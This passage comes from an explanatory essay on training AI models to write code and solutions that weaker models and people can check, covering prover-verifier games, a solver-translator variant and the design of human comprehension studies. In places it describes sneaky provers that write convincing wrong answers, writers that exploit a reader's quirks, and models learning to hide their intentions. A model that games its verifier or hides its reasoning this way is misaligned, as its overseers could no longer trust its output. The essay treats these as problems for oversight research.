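A panel of readers could make these peculiarities matter less. Suppose again that each reader's score is the sum of *H*, which also helps people, and *Q*, which doesn't. If the developer averages the scores of *n* readers, the share of any improvement in the score that reaches people is

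$$\frac{\sigma_H^2}{\sigma_H^2+\sigma_Q^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)}$$

where ρ is the correlation between the quirks of any two readers. The table assumes that *H* and *Q* vary equally for each reader.

| Readers | Share, unrelated quirks (ρ = 0) | Share, partly shared quirks (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 75% | 60% |
| 10 | 91% | 65% |

A few readers with different quirks help more than many similar ones, and adding readers doesn't remove a quirk they all share, such as leniency towards code with the comment "correct code". Using models from different families should lower ρ more than using several sizes from one family. Training may matter too, since the models that Le and colleagues tested matched students' difficulties only if they had learned to reason before answering.

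A panel of four readers with four attempts each uses about as much compute as one similar reader with 16. But the developer has to decide how to combine their scores. With an average, code that one reader can't understand can still earn a high reward if the other three understand it. Using the lowest score prevents this, but noise from a reader as weak as the 1/10,000 verifier could then dominate the reward.

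Kirchner and colleagues used one verifier in each run, and every verifier came from the GPT-4 family. They didn't test whether training with a mixed panel of verifiers would produce code or solutions that people find clearer.

### Limiting what the reader can use

A developer could also make the reader's situation more like a programmer's by showing it one function at a time and taking a little off the writer model's reward for each additional function the reader requests. With the nine-function version of `order_total`, a reader that opened every helper would make eight requests, while the plain version requires none. If the reader succeeded with both and each request took 0.05 off the reward, the writer model would receive 0.60 for the nine-function version and 1.00 for the plain one.

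The deduction could also discourage useful functions, even though well-chosen splits helped programmers in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. But a reader doesn't have to open a function whose name already explains it, and a false name that misleads the reader would lower the writer model's reward by more than the deduction. This works only if the reader is good at deciding what to open, which a very small model may not be.

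Le and colleagues instead limited how much the model could write before answering. The strongest models' accuracy collapsed when the limit was tight. This limit resembles the 45 seconds that OpenAI's contractors had, but the experiment didn't test whether the code that models could still handle under a tight limit was also the code that hurried people could handle.

### Recalibrating against people

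Small models keep improving, so even if this year's are weak enough to need clear code, next year's may not be. The simplest response is to keep using the same open model as the reader, since its parameters don't change. But the writer model will grow. If each new writer used ten times the compute of the last, a reader with 1/100 of the writer's compute would fall to 1/10,000 after two generations, the ratio at which OpenAI's training broke down.

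Developers can also train a weak reader to understand code better. *What I cannot execute, I do not understand* (2025) raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy at predicting program outputs from 37.8% to 49.3% by fine-tuning it on the task, and much further by training it on records of programs as they ran. Such training would make the model a better stand-in for human readers if it corrected mistakes that no programmer would make, but a worse one if it let the model trace tangled code that people couldn't follow.

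Only testing people can show which of these has happened. A developer could regularly have programmers attempt a sample of the model reader's tasks, then choose the model and settings whose successes and failures best match the programmers'. Standard measures of code complexity are a poor substitute for this testing. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), measures designed with human readers in mind predicted models' success with an area under the ROC curve of 0.63, compared with 0.86 for predictors trained on the models' own results.

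Another approach is to train a model to predict people's answers, instead of looking for a model whose weaknesses happen to match theirs. In *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition*, Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues (2026) tested the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and Centaur, a version of it that other researchers had fine-tuned on data from 160 psychology experiments. They gave both models the tasks from nine earlier studies of how programmers understand code, and recorded the probability that each model gave to every participant's answer. The typical probability (the geometric mean) was about 20% for Centaur and 16% for the original Llama.

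Centaur did better in seven of the nine studies, although its overall advantage was small. Both exceptions concerned atoms of confusion, and the researchers think further training on such tasks might help. Part of Centaur's advantage came from predicting the format of answers better, such as a single character, which is unrelated to understanding code.

A strong model can also imitate a beginner when told which mistake to make. Yeltekin described a misconception to each model and asked it to answer as a student who held it. Claude Opus 5 chose the answer that matched the misconception 96.7% of the time, and Qwen2.5 7B did so 38.3% of the time. Qwen3-coder 30B instead gave the correct answer on more than half the questions, apparently because it kept going back to solving the problem. But a developer wouldn't know which misconceptions a new program would trigger, and predicting them is harder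 than imitating them.

Lehmen and colleagues tested models as predictors or imitators of people, as did Yeltekin, but neither study used them as the source of a reward. A writer model trained against Centaur could learn to exploit Centaur's errors about people, just as it could exploit a small reader's errors about code. The programmers whose answers calibrate the reader should therefore not also test the final result.

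## What does legibility cost, and can a separate rewriting step avoid the cost?

Even with a well-chosen reader, a model trained to write legibly as well as correctly can solve fewer problems than one trained only for correctness. This loss of accuracy is called the legibility tax. Kim and Lee put the tax in the OpenAI experiment at about 20 percentage points. The helpful prover solved about 60% of the grade-school problems, while the model trained only for correct answers solved about 80%. OpenAI described the helpful prover's gain in accuracy from training as half the other model's, which would put the starting model at roughly 40%.

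The term adapts the older idea of an alignment tax, any extra cost of making an AI system behave as its developers intend. Leike (2022), in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, suggests measuring lost performance by the extra compute a model needs to recover it. A model that always writes two answers and keeps the better one has a tax of 100%. If attempts were independent and a reliable checker picked out the right answer, two attempts by a model that is right 60% of the time would succeed 84% of the time. Recovering the 20-point loss would then take at most twice the compute. Real attempts tend to fail together on hard problems, so the true tax is probably higher. Leike thinks that even a 10% tax could lose a company many customers in a competitive market.

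Kirchner and colleagues suspect their measurement is too pessimistic. Their prover reasons and justifies its answer in the same text, so pressure to make the justification clear also restricts the reasoning. They propose letting one model reason without this pressure and training a second to turn the result into a clear proof. They also worry that direct pressure on a model's reasoning could teach it to hide its intentions. However, the second model's proof may justify an answer without reflecting how the first model found it.

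### A solver and a translator

Kim and Lee built a version of this proposal called a decoupled prover-verifier game. They first train a solver model only to get the right final answer, then freeze it. A translator model then reads the problem and the solver's solution, and rewrites the solution in clear steps. In its faithful role, the translator must keep the solver's answer. In its sneaky role, it receives the true answer and must write a convincing solution that ends in a different one. A small verifier judges the solutions from both roles, as in the original game.

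Let *s*(*x*) be the solver's solution to problem *x*, and let τ(*s*(*x*)) be the translator's rewrite of it. As before, *c* is 1 for a correct solution and *v* is the verifier's score. The game is meant to produce three properties.

**Faithfulness:** the rewrite ends in the same answer as the solver's solution.

**Completeness:** the verifier fully accepts every rewrite that is correct.

$$\forall x:\quad c(x,\tau(s(x))) = 1 \ \Rightarrow\ v(x,\tau(s(x))) = 1$$

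**Soundness:** the verifier rejects every wrong solution *z*, whatever its source.

$$\forall x,\ \forall z:\quad c(x,z) = 0 \ \Rightarrow\ v(x,z) = 0$$

This is the looser version of completeness described earlier. If the solver answers 57 of 100 problems correctly, an ideal translator produces 57 rewrites that the verifier accepts and 43 that it rejects. Kim and Lee prove that when the verifier commits first, the stable outcomes of their game are exactly those with all three properties.

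When the solver is wrong, a faithful translator must keep the wrong answer, but the reward in the theorem still rises with the verifier's score. On those problems the faithful role is therefore the same as the sneaky one, as Kim and Lee acknowledge in their proof. A perfect verifier would reject the translation anyway, but a real one might not.

To deal with this, they change the faithful translator's reward in training. They standardise the verifier's scores within each group of four rewrites to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A faithful rewrite with an above-average score gets that score as its reward if the solver was right, and minus that score if the solver was wrong. Any rewrite with a below-average score gets −2. The table applies this rule to four invented rewrites that all keep the solver's answer.

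| Rewrite | Standardised score | Reward if the solver was right | Reward if the solver was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 1.2 | −1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| C | −0.6 | −2 | −2 |
| D | −1.0 | −2 | −2 |

When the solver is wrong, the most persuasive rewrite does worse than a mildly persuasive one, as intended, but rewrites C and D do worst. With four rewrites, a standardised score can't exceed about 1.73, so an above-average rewrite always loses less than 2. A rewrite that made the solver's mistake obvious would probably get a low score and the full penalty. The formula limits how convincing the translator makes a wrong answer, but it never rewards the translator for exposing one.

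### What the translator kept and what it left out

Kim and Lee used 16,000 problems from GSM8K-Aug, an enlarged collection of grade-school problems. Half went to the verifier and half to the solver and translator. After eight rounds, they measured accuracy on 1,024 other problems.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver, trained only for correct answers | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
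| Prover from the standard game | 22.3% |

The translator reduced the number of correct answers by one out of 1,024. Its faithfulness was 99.8%, so it changed the solver's answer about twice. By contrast, the standard game produced a prover 34.7 points less accurate than the solver.

Keeping the answer is easy, however, because the translator's prompt includes the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it. The translator can therefore preserve the solver's accuracy by copying one number. The rewrite's value lies in the steps before that number, which faithfulness doesn't measure.

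In one of Kim and Lee's samples, a library lends 42 books on one day and three times as many on the next, and the question asks for the total, which is 168. The faithful translator's final version gives 42 for the first day, works out 126 for the second, and then states the answer as 168 without adding the two. The sneaky translator's final version has the same two steps but gives 126 as the answer. A reader can tell which solution is right only by doing the addition, which a clear solution should have shown. Kim and Lee correctly describe the faithful version as shorter and more direct, but without a human test nobody knows whether it is easier to check.

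Kim and Lee also doubt that separating the two goals explains the whole gap in accuracy. Their standard prover wrote its checkable solution straight away, while the translator started from a solution the solver had already worked out. They say this lack of reasoning beforehand could be another main cause of the prover's low score. Letting the standard prover reason in private before it writes the solution the verifier sees would test this. The baseline also did far worse than OpenAI's, losing about three-fifths of the solver's accuracy instead of a quarter.

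The models were small and old. The solver and translator started from Llama-2-7b-chat, released in 2023, and the verifier from Qwen2-1.5B, released in 2024. An earlier trial with a verifier a third of that size produced only limited improvements in legibility. A stronger solver may write solutions that a translator of the same size can't follow well enough to simplify.

### Rewriting code that already works

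For code, the solver would be a writer model trained only to pass hidden tests. The translator would rewrite each program and earn reward when a weaker model could use the result. A program has no single final answer to copy, so a faithful rewrite has to behave like the original, ideally giving the same output for every valid input. In practice, the developer runs both on a set of tests, discards any rewrite whose output differs from the original's, and keeps the original if no rewrite matches it. Accuracy on those tests then can't fall. The drawbacks are instead extra compute, slower programs, and changes in behaviour that the tests miss.

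Suppose the translator rewrites `f`, the compact leap-year function, as `is_leap_year`, and the two disagree on only three years in every 400. A test on 100 randomly chosen years would expose the difference about 53% of the time, and a test on 1,000 years almost always would. The developer doesn't need an answer key, because running the original gives the expected output for any input. The outputs of both functions repeat every 400 years, so comparing them on 400 consecutive years would prove whether the functions are equivalent. Few real programs are so easy to check exhaustively, and no method can decide equivalence for every pair of programs.

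Stricter tests find faults that ordinary ones miss. In *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards* (2026), training raised a model's score by 19.3 points on the MBPP benchmark but by only 14.3 on MBPP+, which adds tests for unusual inputs. The difference suggests some of the newly successful programs worked only on the easier tests.

Compilers avoid this problem by making only provably correct changes. *ECO* (2025), a paper on a system that speeds up code with language models, describes this as a limitation because a compiler can't make a change that a programmer knows to be safe in context. A model can infer the programmer's intentions from nearby code and comments, but it can get them wrong. A translator restricted to provably safe changes, such as consistent renaming, would never alter a program's behaviour, but it couldn't replace a binary trick with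 the calendar rule unless it could prove that the two match.

A separate rewriting step would often need several attempts, since the mid-sized models in the refactoring experiment by Borg and colleagues frequently broke working programs. But rewriting code afterwards can help people, as it did in the study by Wen and colleagues, where existing programs were split up.

If the original is wrong, a faithful rewrite keeps the bug. It may also make the bug harder to spot, for example by adding a comment that "every fourth year is a leap year" to `is_leap_year`. A useful rewrite would make the missing rule easy to notice. During training, the developer knows from the hidden tests which originals are wrong, so they could reward the translator whenever the reader reaches the right verdict, including a rejection. That would avoid the gap in Kim and Lee's formula. The translator might also fix the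 bug without saying so. Checking the rewrite against the original would then lead to the better program being discarded, so it makes sense to send disagreements to a programmer instead of always trusting the original.

If the original code has to stay because it is faster, the team has two versions, one that runs and one that people read, and must decide which to edit. If people edit the readable version and a model regenerates the fast one, the model acts like a compiler, but its output may change from run to run and comes without proof that the two versions are equivalent. If a model edits the fast version and then regenerates the readable one, the names and structure that people have learned may change after every edit. Either way, the team has to compare the versions after each change to catch bugs that were fixed in one but remain in the other. Crash reports will also point to lines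 in the version that people don't read. If the rewrite is fast enough, it is simpler to ship it and delete the original.

### Measured costs in generated code

Readable code isn't always slower. *Combinatorial Optimization for All* (2025) used several language models to improve existing implementations of ten algorithms. Claude's versions were the simplest, with an average cyclomatic complexity of 5.60, but were slower as a result. Other models produced versions of three algorithms that were both faster and less complex than the originals. *SysLLMatic* (2025), which uses a model to speed up whole applications, likewise reports mixed effects on maintainability.

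Gao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Readability of LLM-Generated Codes through Multitask Representation Engineering*, measured how making code more readable affects its correctness. They took three code models with 13 to 15 billion parameters and compared each model's internal activity on readable and unreadable versions of the same programs. They then added the difference to the model's activity while it wrote code, without retraining it. They did this for comment density, naming and cyclomatic complexity, and could adjust the strength of each. Correctness fell as the strength rose. At the settings they recommend, it fell by 0.79%, 0.95% and 0.28% in the three models.

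These losses are small, but Gao and colleagues measured correctness by asking the models to pick the right program from four options, not by running programs the models wrote. They measured readability with yes-or-no questions about code and by comparing the probabilities the models assigned to readable and unreadable versions. They also offer a theorem as a limit on the damage, but it sets an upper bound on correctness that falls as the steering gets stronger. Such a bound can show that some loss is unavoidable, but it can't guarantee that the loss stays small.

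Comment density is also a doubtful measure of readability. An example program in *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (2026) has the comment "Check if the number is greater than 0" above the line `if x > 0:`. The comment raises the density but adds almost no information.

The broadest evidence comes from *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a single-author paper that reviews 628 studies and adds new experiments. Only 70 of the studies measured any quality besides the one they were trying to improve. Among the techniques with a reported gain, nearly three in ten had no reported results for correctness, and for about a quarter, correctness was unchanged, mixed or lower.

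One of Kadam's experiments resembles a translator whose output is checked by tests. A model repeatedly rewrote its program in response to warnings from a static analyser, a tool that inspects code without running it. The rewrites had to pass the public tests, which the model could use. The rewriting still lowered the share of correct programs on HumanEval+, a stricter version of a standard benchmark, by up to 9.94 percentage points compared with a single attempt. The analyser found fewer problems in the rewritten code, but a model acting as judge rated the code lower for every model tested.

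The loss may be partly specific to HumanEval+. Kadam thinks that its problems have probably leaked into the models' training data, and the strongest models already score near the maximum. If a model remembers a standard solution, rewriting it could make a correct answer wrong. On problems from programming contests held after the models' training ended, no technique changed correctness by more than the margin of error.

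Asking for better code in the prompt uses less compute than rewriting but is unreliable. In Kadam's tests, a single request with quality instructions led to more analyser warnings. Sun, Ståhl and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code*, that such prompts gave unstable results when models patched real software. The programmers in their workshops ranked maintainability and readability above the other qualities.

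Kadam also compared techniques at equal compute. In at least 13 of 16 comparisons, generating several programs and choosing the best with a score based mostly on the analyser matched or beat planning, self-revision and a separate reviewing model. A translator also uses extra compute, so it should be compared with a writer model that uses the same amount to generate several programs and keeps the one the model reader handles best. That method never rewrites a working program, but it can still pick one with a bug that the tests missed. For two of Kadam's four models, correctness on hidden tests fell as the number of programs to choose from grew.

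## How would one test whether people understand the code better?

A researcher could give programmers different versions of the same programs, set them tasks that require understanding the code, and compare how well they do. Research on program comprehension shows which tasks are worth measuring, and recent trials with AI-written code show some of the pitfalls.

### Four versions of each program

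Three of the versions should come from the same base model, so that differences between them reflect how the developer trained or instructed it. One comes from a copy trained only for correctness, and another from a copy also rewarded for code that a weaker model can understand. The correctness-only copy also writes the third, this time with a prompt asking for readable code. A prompt takes almost no compute, so training with a reader is worthwhile only if it helps people more than prompting does. Experienced programmers write the fourth version as a reference.

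The two trained copies should solve about the same share of problems. Otherwise the reader-trained code might be clearer only because that copy's training was gentler. Every program should also pass its hidden tests before the researcher adds any bugs. This excludes problems that at least one of the models can't solve, which are probably the hardest, so the researcher should report how many were excluded.

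Participants shouldn't know who or what wrote a program, and the researcher should format all four versions with the same tool. Each participant should see only one version of each problem, because a second version would be easier to understand whoever wrote it. The researcher can rotate the versions, so that one programmer gets the reader-trained version of problem 1 and the human version of problem 2, and another gets the reverse.

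### Why ratings are not enough

Having programmers rate how readable each version is would be quicker, but Oliveira, Bruno and colleagues (2021) call relying on opinion alone a clear threat to a study's validity. In *Evaluating Code Readability and Legibility*, they reviewed 54 studies that compared ways of writing code and found that nine did this.

People often think they understand code when they don't. *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability* (Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues, 2019) showed Java methods to 63 students and professional developers. Anyone who claimed to understand a method then answered three questions about it. *From Absolute to Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction* (De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro, 2025) reanalysed 440 of the judgments. Participants claimed to understand the code in 304 cases, but they answered all three questions correctly in only 77 of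 those, and in 89 they got one or none right. Some questions concerned external libraries, so a wrong answer doesn't always mean that someone misread the code.

Automatic readability scores are no substitute either. Scalabrino and colleagues tested 121 metrics, including length, number of paths and quality of names, and none correlated significantly with understanding. Combining them helped, but not enough for practical use. One of their examples is a four-line fragment that fetches a browser cookie. Metrics rate it as readable because it is short and has sensible names, but a programmer who doesn't know the library can't tell whether the call might fail or return nothing.

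*The Mind Is a Powerful Place* (2020) mentions one apparent exception among the metrics, Cognitive Complexity, a newer measure that does correlate with understanding. De Silva and colleagues also had more success when their models predicted which of two snippets people would understand better, rather than how well people would understand a single one. These predictions might help choose programs for the experiment, but they shouldn't be used to judge its outcome, because a model could learn to write code that scores well without being clearer.

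In *Code readability assessment and improvement*, Dantas and Maia found that an automatic checker often gave fewer readability warnings for code from language models than for human code from Stack Overflow. They did not test whether programmers understood the code better.

### Choosing the tasks

*On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies* (Arvan, De Silva and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 common measures of understanding. Five professional engineers ranked eight Java methods by difficulty, discussing their disagreements over three rounds. Then 44 students read the same methods, predicted outputs, described what the code did, answered questions about its syntax and rated its difficulty. The table shows how closely some of the students' results matched the engineers' ranking, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

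| Measure | Match with the engineers' ranking |
|---|---|
| Time to predict an output | 0.86 |
| Time to describe what the code does | 0.71 |
| Rating of the task's difficulty | 0.64 |
| Rating of the code's difficulty | 0.50 |
| Correct answers about syntax | −0.37 |

A value of 0.86 means that about 26 of the 28 pairs of methods are in the same order as the engineers put them, and 0.50 means that about 21 are. Ratings are therefore somewhat informative, but less so than the time people take to work out what the code does. Questions about syntax, such as whether a variable appears in a condition, seem to measure something else.

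The engineers' ranking in this study is also an opinion, though a carefully discussed one. The study covered only eight methods of about 20 lines and didn't include bug finding. Arvan and colleagues counted 30 studies in which people had to determine a program's output, nine in which they had to find a bug, and only one in which they had to decide whether code was correct.

Finding bugs should still be the main task, because legibility means a reader can spot errors. Half the programs would contain a planted bug, and participants would have to identify the faulty line or give an input that produces a wrong result.

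The planted bug should have the same effect in every version. In the online shop's function, for example, orders of exactly 5,000 cents get free shipping. Changing `<` to `<=` in the shipping rule makes both the compressed version and the version with named steps charge these orders 500 cents. The researcher can run both programs to confirm they fail on the same inputs. A smaller set of programs with the models' own mistakes would show whether the results hold for bugs that nobody planted.

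The other three tasks would show what kind of understanding has improved:

- **Predict the output.** The researcher records both time and correctness. A separate group should try the same questions with only the specification, to provide a baseline.
- **Explain the code.** Two graders who don't know which version a participant saw mark each description. Even trained graders disagree, and Arvan and colleagues report only moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.57) on this task.
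- **Make a change.** Hidden tests check the edited program, and the researcher records how long the change took.

Each person should see the programs in a random order. In the study by Arvan and colleagues, students got faster as the session went on without becoming less accurate, so whichever version came last would have seemed easier.

### What trials with AI-written code have measured

Most recent trials compare people who wrote code themselves with people who had AI help. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, gave 35 students, academics and developers three small Java tasks. Each person solved one task alone and another with a chatbot, and only read the description of the third. The researchers then planted four bugs in each program the person had produced and five in a ready-made solution to the third task. They told participants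 only afterwards that the study was about understanding, so that nobody would study the code unusually closely.

| Code | Bugs found | Average time | Share of marked lines that were not bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 2.4% |
| Written with the chatbot | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s | 3.4% |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | 12.7% |

People found more bugs in code they had written, partly because they remembered it. They attributed 59.3% of the bugs they found in their own code to memory, compared with 34.3% for the chatbot code. Yet 18 of the 33 people who rated their understanding gave both programs the same rating. People who gave higher ratings tended to find bugs faster, but much of the difference between the programs didn't show up in the ratings.

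The result for unfamiliar code shows how much familiarity matters, so every participant in a test of legibility should be new to every program. The result isn't evidence that AI code is harder to read, because two of the three ready-made solutions also came from a language model.

In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a small web game, some with an agent that edited their code and others with a chatbot that gave only short generic snippets. Students then answered 12 questions about their own code, mostly from memory, and those with the agent scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower. All the students then had 20 minutes to extend their game without the agent. Agent users did slightly better, but this advantage reversed once the researchers allowed for how complete each student's first version was. Scores on a change task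 can therefore reflect a better starting program instead of better understanding, which is another reason to begin with versions that all work.

Balepur and colleagues also found that students understood more when the agent wrote simpler code, and they suggest using readability metrics to train agents. This is encouraging for training models to write clearer code, but the students weren't randomly assigned simple or complex code, so those who understood more may have asked for simpler programs. The negative results on automatic metrics also make those metrics a doubtful training signal.

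In *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), programmers worked on existing code with or without GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. They scored 48% on comprehension questions with Copilot and 52% without it, a difference that was not significant. People who actively checked the code understood it better than those who accepted the assistant's answers. Participants in a legibility test should work without AI help, since an assistant could explain confusing code. Balepur and colleagues found such a ban hard to enforce online, so supervised sessions would be safer.

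### How many judgments the test needs

Suppose programmers judge 70% of programs correctly when the model was trained only for correctness, and the researcher wants to detect a rise to 75%. Each version then needs this many judgments:

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\;\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two accuracies, 0.70 and 0.75, and *p̄* is their average, 0.725. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance test, which counts a difference as real only if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. The 0.84 comes from the desired power of 80%, which is the chance of detecting a real difference of this size. If the true difference is 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, the measured one falls below 1.96 only when it is more than 0.84 standard errors too low, which happens 20% of the time.

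The factor 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² is about 15.7, which statisticians often round up to 16. The required sample is then 16 × 0.725 × 0.275 / 0.05², or about 1,280 judgments per version. Detecting a difference half as large would take roughly four times as many judgments.

| Rise in accuracy | Judgments per version |
|---|---|
| 70% to 75% | 1,280 |
| 70% to 80% | 300 |
| 70% to 85% | 120 |

Detecting the smallest rise with four versions requires 5,120 judgments. At ten minutes each, that is about 850 hours of programmers' time, nearly five times as long as the 177-hour study in which programmers repaired competition programs.

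The formula assumes independent judgments, but judgments by the same person aren't independent. A skilled programmer tends to get most programs right whichever version they see. If each person judges only one version, the required number of judgments rises by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where *m* is the number of judgments per person and ρ is the correlation between two judgments by the same person. The table assumes a modest correlation of 0.05.

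| Judgments per person | Judgments per version | People per version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,280 | 1,280 |
| 10 | 1,850 | 185 |
| 20 | 2,490 | 124 |
| 200 | 14,000 | 70 |

Collecting more judgments from the same people helps less and less. Even with thousands from each person, the researcher would need about 64 people per version. Rotating the versions reduces this problem because every participant judges all four, so differences in general skill cancel out of the comparison. Rotation doesn't remove any differences in how much a particular version helps each person.

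Programs create the same difficulty. If 1,280 judgments all concern the same 20 programs, the result may not generalize to others, so it is better to use several hundred programs. The analysis should also account for differences among both people and programs. Oertel and colleagues used a linear mixed-effects model, a regression that includes a separate term for each person's general ability. A legibility test would also need a similar term for each program.

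### What different results would mean

The weaker model used as the reader in training, and several models not used in training, should attempt the same tasks as the programmers: finding bugs, predicting what the code does and changing it. The table compares the version trained with a reader to the version trained only for correctness.

| Training reader | Held-out readers | People | Likely explanation |
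|---|---|---|---|
| Better | Better | Better | The code is clearer, and the benefit transferred to people |
| Better | No better | No better | The code suits only the training reader |
| Better | Better | No better | The models share a habit that people lack, such as relying heavily on names |
| Better | Better | Worse | Something that helps models gets in people's way, such as many tiny functions |
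| Better | No better | Better | The held-out readers were too weak or too strong to benefit |

A small experiment can easily miss a real gain, so a lack of statistical significance isn't enough to show that the code is "no better." With 1,280 independent judgments per version, the margin of error on the difference is about 3.5 percentage points. If the measured difference were zero, the researcher could rule out a gain much larger than that, but not a gain of two points.

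People might also improve at some tasks and not others. If they predict outputs faster but find no more bugs, the code is easier to follow but not easier to check. If they do better than with the correctness-only version but no better than with the prompted version, the training worked, though a prompt would have worked as well.

Average accuracy can rise even when people catch fewer bugs. Suppose programmers approve 80% of the correct programs and catch 60% of the bugs in the correctness-only version, for an average of 70%. With the reader-trained version, they approve 96% of the correct programs but catch only 54% of the bugs, which raises the average to 75%. The researcher should therefore report the two rates separately, and should claim better legibility only if people catch a larger share of the bugs.

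### A test on a larger codebase

Short programs can't show whether a programmer can find their way around a large project. In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) had developers add a feature to a Java web application, some with AI assistants and some without. New, randomly assigned developers then extended the code without AI help. The researchers found no significant difference in how long this took or in the quality of the final code.

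The second phase had only 75 participants, so the experiment could reliably detect only a large difference, of about 0.66 standard deviations. The researchers had calculated that they needed 128 participants to detect a difference of 0.5. The same rule of thumb gives this number, since 16 divided by 0.5² is 64 people per group. Detecting a difference of 0.2 would take 400 people per group.

Measuring time was also difficult. Of the 151 participants in both phases, 73 didn't finish in one sitting, so the researchers largely had to rely on participants' estimates of their working time. The analysis also left out solutions that failed the acceptance tests. If confusing code makes more people give up or fail, excluding them can make the code look easier than it is.

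A researcher could take four copies of an existing project and have the same ten features added to each, one after another. The reader-trained model would extend one copy, human developers another, and the correctness-only model the other two, one of them with instructions to write readable code. The researcher would fix any bugs that tests revealed, so that participants wouldn't inherit faults from earlier changes. New developers would then add an eleventh feature in a supervised session and look for a planted bug that depends on code in two different files. Unfinished attempts would count as failures. Several projects would be better than one, because a model might organise a web application clearly but write a confusing compiler.
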